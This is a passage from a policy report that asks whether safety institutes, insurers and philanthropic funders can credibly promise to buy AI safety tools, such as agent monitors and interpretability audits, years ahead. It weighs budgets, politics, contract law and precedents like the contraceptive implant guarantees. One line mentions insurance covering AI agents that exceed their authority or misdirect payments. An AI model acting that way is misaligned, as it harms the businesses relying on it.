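A separate House bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and give the institute a fourth name. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer adds that House rules prevented the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

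The bill's figures for the six years add up to $120 million, but a tool maker could not count on the institute having that money, because an authorisation only permits Congress to appropriate money later. The appropriations committee had already proposed $5 million less than the bill's figure for the first of those years.

By early December 2026 Congress had not settled the institute's budget for fiscal 2027, so the institute was operating under the temporary funding law. The Senate's version of the bill covering the Commerce Department had appeared only on 12 November, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

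Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes a White House list of programmes that would need extra money or powers if Congress extended the temporary funding law to 31 March. Akin's examples include submarines, missile defence and NASA's Moon programme, but not the AI institute. If Congress instead used temporary funding for the whole year, increases wouldn't take effect without specific exceptions, according to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding*. The institute might then have to wait until October 2027 to receive more than about $10 million.

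### A difficult year in Washington

A tool maker would have reason to worry about the US institute even if its budget were much larger. In April 2026 the White House removed the institute's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. In May the Commerce Department took down a description of the institute's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of AI models.

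Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been running the institute. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who said the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could now soften findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the institute more influence and money.

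Some evidence supports the second view. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources", and the White House had already asked Congress to more than double its budget. But that request included $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models, and two months later the administration stopped their publication. A tool maker that treated the April request as a plan would have misjudged what the institute would be doing by the summer.

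The ban on publication also makes the institute less useful as a certifier. Its staff can still test a tool, perhaps well, but a favourable result won't persuade other customers to buy if nobody outside government can read it. The removal of Burns suggests a further risk. If officials will dismiss a director because of a former employer, a tool maker founded by people from the same company might doubt that those officials would honour a discretionary purchase.

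### Smaller budgets in Canada and Brussels

Canada announced its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That budget covers a longer period than the US institute's, but the entire sum is less than the $40 million payment (about C$55 million), so the government would have to find new money for a commitment of that size. The institute could more easily contribute to a purchase led by a richer partner, as it already does with the Alignment Project. We found no tender from the institute for evaluation tools.

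The EU's AI Office has bought tools and technical help. In July 2025 it invited bids for work worth about €9 million, split into six lots. Five covered particular risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. The sixth was for software to evaluate AI agents. The Commission would sign with the winners before the work began, so bidders did not have to finance a tool for years in the hope of a sale. The payment in the base example is almost four times the value of the whole tender. We found no separate annual budget for the AI Office and no promise from it to buy a finished tool years ahead.

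The table compares the $40 million payment with the institutes' budgets, using rough exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound and C$1.38 to the US dollar.

| Institute and budget | Amount per year | Years of budget needed to pay $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| UK, reported annual budget | £66 million | 0.5 |
| UK, if it receives the extra £120 million over three years | £106 million | 0.3 |
| US, fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 4.0 |
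| US, House Appropriations Committee's proposal for 2027 | Up to $15 million | 2.7 |
| US, president's request for 2027 | $28 million | 1.4 |
| US, sum the House bill's sponsor wants | $100 million | 0.4 |
| Canada, five-year budget divided evenly | C$10 million | 5.5 |

These ratios overstate what the institutes could spend on tools, because most of their money is already needed for researchers' pay and computing time. An institute that spent half its yearly budget on one tool would probably have to lay off some of the staff who would use it.

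### Does expertise make up for a small budget?

The best argument for the institutes as buyers is that they would use the tools. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that AISI was evaluating the latest advanced models in October. Better tools would help with this work. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave. Checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. An institute that tests agents every month would itself lose out if it refused to pay for a monitor that reliably found such mistakes.

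AISI's staff could also write good requirements for the monitor. They might plant 50 harmful actions in thousands of agent records and require the monitor to find 45 of them with few false alarms. A general procurement agency would struggle to judge whether that test was too easy. AISI has shown that it can find faults that matter to frontier developers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of testing some recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none from the US institute.

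However, an institute with such capable staff can build its own tools. AISI's engineers wrote Inspect, a program for running evaluations that the institute has given away since 2024. If a tool maker demonstrates its monitor before the contract protects the method, AISI may decide that its own team could write something similar for less than the agreed price. It could do so in good faith, because public servants are supposed to avoid paying for things they can make more cheaply.

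The institutes' need for a tool can also disappear if frontier developers stop cooperating. Neither AISI nor the US institute can force a company to hand over a model. An interpretability audit requires access to a model's internals, which companies guard closely, so an institute might promise to buy ten audits and then have no models to run them on. The contract should make the institute pay once the method passes its test on models that both sides already have. Otherwise the tool maker's payment will depend on OpenAI's or Anthropic's cooperation as well as the institute's promise.

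The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, appoint outside experts to help, and fine companies that break the rules. These powers give the AI Office a lasting reason to want good tools, even if a frontier developer objects. A purchase commitment from the Commission, with the full price charged to the EU budget at signing, would therefore be more credible than the AI Office's past spending might suggest.

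Staff turnover weakens the institutes' advantage in expertise. Kratsios wants specialists to join the US institute for "tours of duty", because private companies can pay them much more. The person who writes a specification in 2026 will therefore probably have left by 2029. A successor might prefer a different method, or not understand why the institute wanted this one. The tool maker should get the test and the planted examples written into the contract, or have a third party hold them, before the original experts leave.

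On this evidence, a promise to buy from the US institute shouldn't persuade anyone to invest in the $40 million tool. The institute couldn't obligate the price from its own budget, and its political troubles would make a promise that depended on later appropriations hard to believe. AISI could perhaps afford the tool, but only if its department prioritized the purchase for several years.

A smaller commitment from AISI is much easier to believe. Suppose every sum in the base example is a tenth as large, so the tool maker spends $1 million and AISI promises $4 million. That is about £3 million, or 5% of AISI's annual budget. If the tool takes two years and the contract is signed at the end of 2026, AISI would pay at the end of 2028. That date falls within the current plans for day-to-day spending and before the latest date for the next general election. With the same odds of success, the tool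 maker would expect to break even if it put the chance of payment at 61%.

A signed contract with a precise test, which the department has no right to leave early, seems a reasonable bet for a tool maker. The 2027 spending review could still reduce AISI's budget, but a department would save little by breaking a £3 million contract and might have to pay damages. The tool maker should keep the right to sell the tool elsewhere, since AISI's use of it could help convince other buyers.

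## Insurers as buyers

An insurer gains from a safety tool only if the tool reduces claims from companies it still insures. If a monitor stops a company's AI agent from deleting a client's records, the company's insurer avoids paying for the damage. The client also benefits, but the insurer can't charge the client for that benefit. And since most business policies last a year, the company may have moved to another insurer by the time the monitor prevents its next accident.

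### What a tool is worth to an insurer

An insurer that pays $300 million a year in claims involving AI would save $15 million in the first year if the $40 million tool in the base example cut those claims by 5%. If the insurer kept 85% of its business at each renewal, it would save $12.75 million in the second year and about $10.8 million in the third. The three-year total of $38.6 million is less than the price of the tool, even before allowing for the wait.

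The sum ignores new customers, because an insurer competing for them would have to offer premiums that already reflect the lower claims. It covers only three years because a tool built for one generation of AI systems may be of little use on the next. If the tool lasted a fourth year and the insurer wanted an 8% yearly return, the savings would be worth $40.2 million on the day the insurer paid, so the insurer would barely break even.

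Even $38.6 million is a generous estimate, because it assumes that the customers who stay keep paying the old premiums. A rival can see that these customers now have fewer accidents, and can afford to offer them a lower price because it didn't pay for the tool. The first insurer then has to match the offer or lose them.

| Illustrative case, over three years | Savings | Value at 8% when the insurer pays |
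|---|---|---|
| Every customer stays and premiums don't fall | $45.0 million | $38.7 million |
| The insurer keeps 85% of its business each year | $38.6 million | $33.4 million |
| It also passes on half the savings from the second year | $26.8 million | $23.7 million |

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) treats this as one of the main reasons competing insurers underinvest in prevention. He cites research on Swiss housing insurance, where monopoly insurers spent more on reducing losses. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, so he has an interest in the answer, but here he concedes a point to the sceptics.

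The type of policy can also affect whether an insurer benefits from the safety tools it pays for. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with a lawyer who acts for policyholders, explains that cover for professional errors usually applies to claims made during the policy period, even if the mistake happened earlier. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in November, its owner changes insurer in January, and the victim sues in March. The new insurer will often have to pay. If the old insurer had paid for a monitor that prevented the mistake, the saving would have gone to the new one.

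A tool that measures risk could be worth more to an insurer than one that reduces it. If an insurer can tell which applicants have unreliable agents, it can turn those applicants away and leave them to its competitors. It keeps that advantage only while competitors lack the tool, so it may ask for exclusive use. A tool maker that agrees gives up its other sales and, as a result, most of its fallback payment.

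Liability insurers can also reduce claims more cheaply by making their customers harder to sue. Trout cites research on cyber insurance in which insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging findings confidential. If an interpretability audit found a hidden behaviour and the frontier developer released the model anyway, the audit could make it easier for a victim's lawyer to prove negligence. Some liability insurers might therefore prefer that such audits not be done.

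### If an insurer did sign

An insurer's promise to buy is more credible than most once it has signed a contract. No legislature has to approve the money, and the insurer can't terminate for convenience unless the contract allows it. If the insurer breaks the contract, a court can award the tool maker its lost profit. Insurers must also hold capital against bad years. Trout describes how supervisors intervene more as that capital runs down, and take control of the company as a last resort. A reinsurer such as Munich Re, which earns billions of euros a year by insuring other insurers and large risks, could manage a $40 million bill.

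Supervisors' job is to protect policyholders, though. If an insurer fails, American and European law generally puts policyholders ahead of suppliers, so a tool maker with an unpaid invoice might get little. The risk is small with a large insurer, and the tool maker can check the insurer's published credit rating.

The credibility of a commitment to buy safety tools depends partly on which company signs it. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* lists the AI insurance start-ups AIUC and Armilla as coverholders at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. A coverholder sells policies on behalf of insurers, who bear the losses. Such a start-up could promise only its own money, while most of the savings from a safety tool would go to the insurers whose policies it sells.

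An insurer may also leave AI insurance before the tool is finished, since it can stop renewing policies within a year. It would then owe $40 million for a tool that protects none of its customers, giving it a strong incentive to argue that the tool had narrowly failed its test. Insurers are also experienced at disputing claims. The contract therefore needs an outside judge and a precise specification, as it would with a safety institute. With those in place, a tool maker could reasonably put the probability of payment well above 73%, which it could not do for most public buyers. However, it would be difficult to find an insurer that wants to sign.

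### Making customers use a tool

Insurers more often influence safety by pushing their customers to buy tools than by buying tools themselves. They can charge less to a company that uses a certain kind of tool, or refuse to cover one that doesn't. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives the example of cyber insurers, who reduce premiums for customers with good security and turn away some with poor security.

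An insurer can't sensibly offer a discount larger than the claims it expects a tool to prevent, so a discount may not be enough to sell an expensive tool. Trout puts typical premiums for technology companies' professional liability at 0.3% to 3% of the policy limit, the most the insurer will pay out. He thinks insurers would want over 10% to cover catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The premium on a $50 million policy would be $1.5 million at 3% and $5 million at 10%. If a $1 million interpretability audit cut expected claims by 5%, the insurer could take no more than about $75,000 off the lower premium or $250,000 off the higher one, which is too little to persuade a company to buy the audit.

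An insurer's requirement can create far more demand. A company that needs insurance to win contracts will pay much more than $250,000 to stay insured. But the insurer can drop the requirement at the next renewal, and the customer can look for an insurer that never had it. Insurers also tend to require a type of control or a certificate, so the customer can choose a rival's product. If the expected sales never come, the tool maker has no legal claim against anyone.

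In the investment calculation, an insurer's requirement that its policyholders use a tool therefore belongs in the fallback payment, as an estimate of sales to others. Only a signed purchase creates a debt that a lender would accept as security. An insurer could combine the benefits of both by buying, say, 200 licences for a monitor and giving them to its policyholders. The tool maker would then have users and a buyer that owes it money, and the insurer would know that the customers whose claims it wants to reduce had the tool.

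### AI insurance in 2026

Insurers already carry a lot of AI risk, much of it unintentionally. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that it falls under ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls this risk largely unpriced. It has authors from AIUC, Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali, among others, and is the fullest account so far of how the industry sees AI agents. An insurer with silent exposure may have a strong reason to want a safety tool without knowing it, because it doesn't record which of its claims involve AI and so can't work out what a 5% reduction in those claims would save.

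Many insurers are preparing to exclude the risk instead. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Trout and colleagues report that W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and that regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for these policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

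Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG, Chubb and others have the standard wording available, but Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Customers are also resisting. In October, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would recommend clients look elsewhere. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that companies may hold back from using AI they can't insure. The exclusions matter to tool makers because an insurer saves nothing by preventing a loss it no longer covers.

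A few insurers sell policies that cover AI explicitly. Since 2018, Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI models, paying out if their accuracy falls below an agreed level. Its cover for model errors now goes up to $50 million. Chaucer, a Lloyd's insurer, and Armilla jointly offer at least $25 million of cover for AI liability and $10 million for cyber losses, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. From 1 January 2027, Cowbell, a cyber insurer, will sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy can cover agents that exceed their authority, misdirect payments or run up large usage bills.

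Neither insurers nor regulators appear to have published total premiums for these policies, and Trout and colleagues want regulators to start collecting that figure. An insurer would have to pay out six policies with $50 million limits in full every year to reach the $300 million of yearly claims in the example. An insurer with that much exposure to AI claims is therefore much more likely to have it through silent cover than through specialist policies.

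The $50 million ceiling also means that these policies do little for frontier developers. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer that much by 2030 if they cooperate on data, standards and testing. Until then, specialist AI insurers will have more use for tools that check a business's AI agents than for audits of frontier models.

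Policy exclusions also give insurers less reason to buy audits of widely used models. Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply more than 80% of the AI models businesses use, so one flaw could cause thousands of claims at once. Insurers limit that exposure by excluding failures at the company that supplies the model. An audit that finds a dangerous flaw in a widely used model could prevent enormous losses, but AI insurers would have agreed to pay for few of them.

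Bloomberg Law notes that some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems, which the policyholder can't explain. This exclusion might help the maker of an interpretability audit. If the audit satisfied an insurer that a system was no longer a black box, the policyholder could get cover it couldn't otherwise get, which is worth much more than a 5% discount. No existing method can do this for frontier models, and an insurer would have to put in writing what it would accept as an explanation.

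### Standards that change every quarter

Underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, increasingly want evidence from tests. Help Net Security's interviewer listed evaluation results and bias testing records among the documents underwriters now request. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems when it sets its terms, and AIUC certifies AI models. Makers of evaluation software can already sell to this market without a purchase commitment, though an insurer that becomes good at testing may compete with them.

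Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers reward customers who meet a recognised standard, and compare several candidates. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, requires a company to test its AI systems but sets no passing score. AIUC-1, which AIUC publishes, sets passing scores and requires an outside evaluator to repeat the tests every quarter. It also requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check whether an agent's sources support its answers. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC. They disclose this and acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than ISO 42001.

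A quarterly testing requirement gives companies that sell tests a regular income, but it is harder to plan a new tool around one because AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. A tool maker that started a three-year project to meet one of its requirements would see about twelve revisions before it had anything to sell. ISO will probably revise ISO 42001 only about every five years, but that standard is so general that a customer could meet it without buying any particular tool.

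### What insurers have paid for before

Fire insurers faced a comparable problem when electricity was new. In 1894 they funded a small laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment. An engineer named William Merrill started it with about $350 worth of apparatus, and it became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Because shops and insurers looked for the UL mark, manufacturers began paying fees for the tests, and insurers no longer fund the laboratory. The insurers had paid to find out which products were safe but left manufacturers to pay for developing safer ones.

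The largest guaranteed sales came later, from building codes. Trout and colleagues give the example of a circuit breaker that detects dangerous sparking in household wiring. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and published a standard for it in late 1996. In 1999 the model electrical code used across the United States required it. A manufacturer that began development in 1995 had no promised buyer and couldn't have known that the code would change. Once states adopted the new code, builders had to buy the breakers whichever insurer they used. AI insurers could help safety tools become legally required in the same way, but a tool maker would have to stay in business until lawmakers acted.

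Car insurers have funded safety research continuously for even longer. Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and insurers still pay for it. Joint funding reduces free-riding by rivals, though each insurer would still rather let the others pay. The institute buys new cars from dealers, crash-tests them and publishes the ratings. It also pressed carmakers to fit automatic emergency braking, and in 2016 twenty of them promised to make it standard on nearly all new cars by 2022.

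That promise gave the makers of sensors and braking software a market, but the buyers were carmakers, who passed the cost on to drivers. Trout notes that insurers also lobbied for airbags, but an important early order came from a government agency, the General Services Administration. In the mid-1980s it ordered about 5,000 Fords with a driver's airbag, when American carmakers sold hardly any cars with one.

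Nuclear insurers had a stronger motive. In the 1950s no insurer would cover a reactor alone, so companies formed pools to share the risk. Congress also capped the liability of both the insurers and the reactor owners. The successor to those pools, American Nuclear Insurers, still employs nuclear engineers and inspects power plants. Plant owners fund this work through their premiums, which depend partly on the inspectors' findings.

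Trout attributes much of this effort to American Nuclear Insurers' monopoly on some of the cover that plant owners must buy. Its customers can't leave for a rival that has spent nothing on inspections. The pools also put part of each premium into a reserve, which they can return to plant owners after ten years if claims have been low, so both sides have reason to care about accidents a decade away. If the insurer in the $300 million example had customers who couldn't leave and premiums that rivals couldn't undercut, a tool that lasted ten years would save it $150 million before discounting. Even so, nuclear insurers have mostly spent money on plant inspections, and there is no well-known case of their promising to buy a safety device that nobody had yet built.

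Among insurers, cyber insurers come closest to buying from firms like a safety tool maker. When hackers break into an insured company, it usually calls an investigator or law firm from its insurer's approved panel. The insurer pays for each incident the policy covers, at rates agreed in advance. A place on the panel normally guarantees no minimum amount of work, and the insurer can replace a firm at review. Trout and colleagues want insurers to set up similar panels for AI incidents. These would suit a company that already has software for working out why an agent went wrong, but the company couldn't borrow much against the fees it hoped to earn.

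In 2019 Marsh persuaded eight cyber insurers to judge security products themselves. Companies submitted more than 150, and the insurers endorsed 17 that they thought would reduce cyber risk. Customers who used an endorsed product could be considered for better policy terms, but the insurers didn't commit to buying any. The products were already on sale, so the endorsements could help them sell but came too late to help fund their invention.

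### A promise an insurer might make

Insurers in these precedents paid to test products, inspect sites and deal with accidents, sometimes for decades. Manufacturers paid for invention and recovered the cost from customers. An insurer's offer to buy an AI safety tool for $40 million three years from now would therefore be unusual, and the tool maker would have reason to question it closely.

An insurer that keeps its customers for longer might be a better buyer. Trout proposes a law that would make the main frontier developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. The law would bar them from using captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive would put little pressure on its parent to be careful. If the mutual bought a safety tool that reduced claims, the savings would belong to the same companies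 that had paid for the tool, and they would have no rival insurer to switch to. No government has adopted the proposal, so a tool maker cannot yet borrow against a purchase commitment from such an insurer.

A large insurer could more plausibly promise a tenth as much for a tool that takes one year to build. If a $4 million monitor cut $300 million of yearly claims by 5%, it would pay for itself in a little over three months, before many customers had left or rivals had reacted. If the tool maker's costs and its sales to others were also a tenth of those in the base example, it would need about a 51% chance of payment. The chance should be comfortably higher than that if the insurer that bears the losses signs the contract, and the contract includes an independent test and no early exit.

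## Philanthropic funders as buyers

A philanthropic funder can promise money for 2029 without a legislature's approval, and no election will remove the people who made the promise. Whether it will have the money then depends on its source, which may be an endowment, a living donor's yearly gifts, or shares in an AI company.

### Endowments, yearly gifts and AI shares

An endowment is a pool of investments that a funder already controls. A separate trust holds the Gates Foundation's endowment, and the foundation has a legal right to demand all of it. The foundation's *Consolidated Financial Statements* put the trust's net assets at $89.2 billion at the end of 2025. The $40 million payment in the base example would take less than 0.05% of that. The foundation plans to spend everything and close by 2045, which gives any tool maker enough time. However, AI safety isn't one of its main interests.

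A tool maker reading a funder's accounts should check the notes as well as the balance sheet. The Gates Foundation owed grantees $4.9 billion at the end of 2025, including $258 million due in 2029. It had also promised $2.6 billion on conditions that grantees hadn't yet met. Those conditional promises appear only in a note, as would a promise to buy a tool that doesn't exist yet.

A funder that relies on yearly gifts may be able to plan its budget only a year ahead, even if the donor is a billionaire. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2021 it tentatively planned to give $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023 to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. After technology shares fell, Coefficient cut the 2022 figure to $350 million. In 2023 it settled on $300 million over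 three years, or about $100 million a year. For 2026, GiveWell reports a commitment of $175 million. Coefficient broke no contract, but a charity that had budgeted on the original plan for 2023 would have expected about five times the eventual amount.

A living donor can promise further ahead. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, publicly pledged to give a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024. For most of that period he tied the minimum to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. By his own account he gave $44 million in 2023 against a pledge of $23.8 million, and $51 million in 2024 against $42 million. That is a good record, but a grantee couldn't have known the dollar amounts in advance, and they could have fallen instead of rising.

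Shares in AI companies are the newest source of money, and potentially a huge one. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in October 2025. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at about $37.8 billion.

A tool maker needs cash, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell because the company often decides who may buy them and when. After a stock market listing, insiders usually have to wait several months to sell.

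The shares may also be worth much less by then. If a donor with $100 million of AI shares promises $40 million and the shares fall by 70%, only $30 million is left. The OpenAI Foundation could still afford the payment if its stake lost 99% of its value, but it would then have to cut many larger promises. A crash would probably hurt the tool maker's other sales too, because AI companies short of money would buy fewer audits, so the tool maker could lose its fallback payment when it most needed it. To reduce this risk, it should ask the donor to sell $40 million of shares when they sign the contract and keep the proceeds in cash or government bonds.

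### When a court would enforce a pledge

Courts in England and the United States don't normally enforce a promise to make a gift. A binding contract needs consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange. In the English case Re Hudson (1885), a donor promised £20,000 to pay off the debts of Congregational chapels and died after paying £12,000. The court held that his estate didn't owe the rest because he had received nothing in return for his promise.

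American courts are more willing to enforce a pledge if somebody has relied on it. Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US law that courts can choose to follow, sets out the rule. A promise can bind the person who made it if that person should have expected others to act on it, others did act, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. The Restatement treats a "charitable subscription", or pledge to a charity, as binding without proof that the charity acted on it.

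States differ on whether to follow the special rule for charities. Iowa's supreme court adopted it in 1974. In 1989 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's oral promise of $25,000 to his synagogue. The synagogue had budgeted the money for a library, but the court held that this wasn't enough to show reliance.

A tool maker that is an ordinary company can't use the rule for charities, so it would have to prove that it relied on the funder's promise. Even if it won, the court could limit the award to what it had spent, which is $10 million in the base example. If it could also keep $5 million from other sales, it would need about a 62% chance that the funder would pay voluntarily, compared with 73% if it had no claim. A funder's general announcement that it will spend billions on AI safety is weaker still.

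A signed purchase contract avoids most of these difficulties. The tool maker promises to develop and deliver the tool, the funder promises to pay for it, and each promise is consideration for the other. As with an insurer, the tool maker can sue for lost profit, and the funder can't terminate for convenience unless the contract says so. The tool maker should check for clauses, common in grant agreements, that let a funder withhold later payments at its discretion, because they barely commit the funder to paying.

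A contract to buy tools should bind an organisation that holds enough money to pay for them. Coefficient mainly recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. Other donors use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that legally owns the money and takes the donor's advice on how to use it. Only the charity, not the donor, can promise that such a fund will buy a tool.

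### What charity law allows

A charity can pay a private company for something that serves its charitable purpose, as when it buys vaccines from a drug manufacturer. The price has to be reasonable, and any private benefit has to be incidental to the public one. An interpretability audit may not meet the second condition, because a frontier developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would get a $1 million audit free. The charity would have a stronger case if the developer had to publish the results or if other auditors could use the method. But giving away the method would reduce the tool maker's later sales, so the tool maker should ask for a higher price.

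US private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, face stricter rules. They generally can't buy from their major donors, their managers or those people's close relatives, or from companies in which these people together own more than 35%. The ban applies even at a bargain price. AI safety is a small field in which the same people fund charities and invest in start-ups, so a tool maker should compare its shareholders with the foundation's donors before starting work.

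These foundations must also spend about 5% of their investment assets on charitable work each year. Money set aside for a purchase in three years doesn't normally count until the foundation spends it. The tax authorities can approve an exception if the project needs the money set aside and the foundation will spend it within five years, so a purchase three years away could qualify. Some donors avoid these rules by giving through an ordinary company, which can buy whatever it likes, but they get no charitable tax deduction.

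### What AI safety funders offer now

Coefficient Giving is the biggest funder in AI safety "by far", according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving across all causes grew by more than half in 2025. That total included over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, and Coefficient planned to expand again in 2026. Its typical grants are far smaller and shorter than the promise in the base example. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance describes grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. But it gave Redwood Research about $36.6 million in a single grant, so a $40 million purchase wouldn't be out of its range.

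Coefficient might find a purchase commitment convenient. In 2025, its technical AI safety team had three people to assess more than $140 million in grants. A commitment would require them to write one very good test, which is hard, but they wouldn't have to predict which teams would pass it.

The OpenAI Foundation has made an "initial $25 billion commitment" to curing diseases and to AI resilience, which includes technical ways to reduce AI's risks. In March 2026 it said that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, spread over these and two other areas. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years. We found no published deadline for spending it and no fixed share for AI safety. The foundation has kept a smaller promise, the $50 million fund for non-profits that it launched in September 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports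 that it has awarded the full amount and committed another $50 million for 2026. Those grants went to existing organisations, which didn't have to invest first to receive them.

Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects in 2025. A later call offered some teams more than $5 million over up to three years. Schmidt Sciences also helps fund the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mostly finances, distributed roughly $34 million in 2025. Each assessor rates how much good more money would do at each applicant, and a program uses the ratings to propose how to divide the budget. The fund starts this process again each round, so an applicant can't tell in 2026 what the assessors of 2029 will favour.

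We found no signed commitment by any of the four funders to buy a safety tool that doesn't yet exist. They mainly give grants, and one would have to draft its first such contract largely from scratch. The Gates Foundation has far more experience with commitments of this kind.

### The contraceptive implant guarantees

In 2012 a contraceptive implant cost aid agencies about $18. An implant prevents pregnancy for three to five years and was among the cheapest methods per year of use, but the upfront price made it hard to buy in quantity. Only two suppliers, Bayer and Merck, had World Health Organization approval. Neither wanted to expand production, because orders depended on aid budgets that were hard to predict.

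The Gates Foundation and three partners offered suppliers volume guarantees. Under a volume guarantee, a funder promises that customers will together order at least a stated quantity, and pays for any shortfall. If a foundation guaranteed sales of ten audits at $1 million each and frontier developers bought only six, it would owe the tool maker $4 million.

Bayer agreed to cut its price from $18 to $8.50 an implant, starting in January 2013, in return for guaranteed sales of 27 million implants over six years. Merck accepted a similar deal in May for 13 million implants and cut its price by about half. According to *Guaranteed Impact*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the funders' legally binding agreements totalled $340 million, the cost of 40 million implants at $8.50. The Gates Foundation's part was $120 million. *Guarantees*, by the Swedish aid agency Sida, gives a higher total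 of $409 million and reports that Norway's aid agency took 49% of the risk, the Gates Foundation 29%, and Sida and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation 11% each.

The funders took a real risk, because the two deals together guaranteed almost three times the volume sold before the price cuts. Natalie Revelle, who led the work at the Gates Foundation, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that she had worried about walking around with suitcases of spare implants. A large claim on one contract could have used up the reserves behind all the foundation's charitable investments.

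Demand instead grew. *Scaling Up Access to Implants* (Braun and Grever, 2020) reports that orders for the world's 69 poorest countries rose from 1.7 million implants in 2010 to 10.8 million in 2018, and that buyers saved more than $500 million compared with the old price. Both companies kept the lower price for five years after the guarantees ended. Merck later extended its lower price to the end of 2025, under a new agreement with the foundation to expand production, according to Global Health Progress' *IMPLANON Access Initiative*.

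The guarantees probably deserve some of the credit, but not all. Orders had already more than doubled between 2011 and 2012, before the price fell. Governments were also promising more money for family planning, and Braun and Grever's interviewees found it hard to separate the causes. Braun and Grever work for the consultancy that ran the programme's secretariat, so their evaluation wasn't independent. A manufacturer told them that the thin profit margin had made it difficult to persuade the company to invest in more capacity.

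We found no report that the funders had to pay for unsold implants, but they may have come closer to paying than the headlines suggest. Braun and Grever's yearly figures add up to about 42 million implants from 2013 to 2018, just above the 40 million guaranteed, although the data leave out some purchases. Merck's sales in 2018 were more than four times its agreed minimum, so Bayer may have sold much less than its share, but we found no full sales figures by supplier.

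These deals offer a tool maker some reassurance, because they show that a foundation will sign a six-year contract for a large sum and that big companies will act on it. But other people bought the implants, so the deals don't show how a foundation behaves when it regrets a promise. The implants' basic design was also 30 years old, so the suppliers had to expand factories rather than invent anything.

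A guarantee for a new interpretability audit would be riskier for the funder than the Gates Foundation's guarantee for contraceptive implants. Aid agencies already bought implants, and the foundation knew their plans well because it gave grants to many of them. Frontier developers have no comparable history of buying interpretability audits, so a funder should expect to pay for most of the guaranteed quantity itself. By 2016 the foundation had become reluctant to offer another implant guarantee. Revelle feared that companies would start demanding guarantees for things they would have done anyway.

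### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

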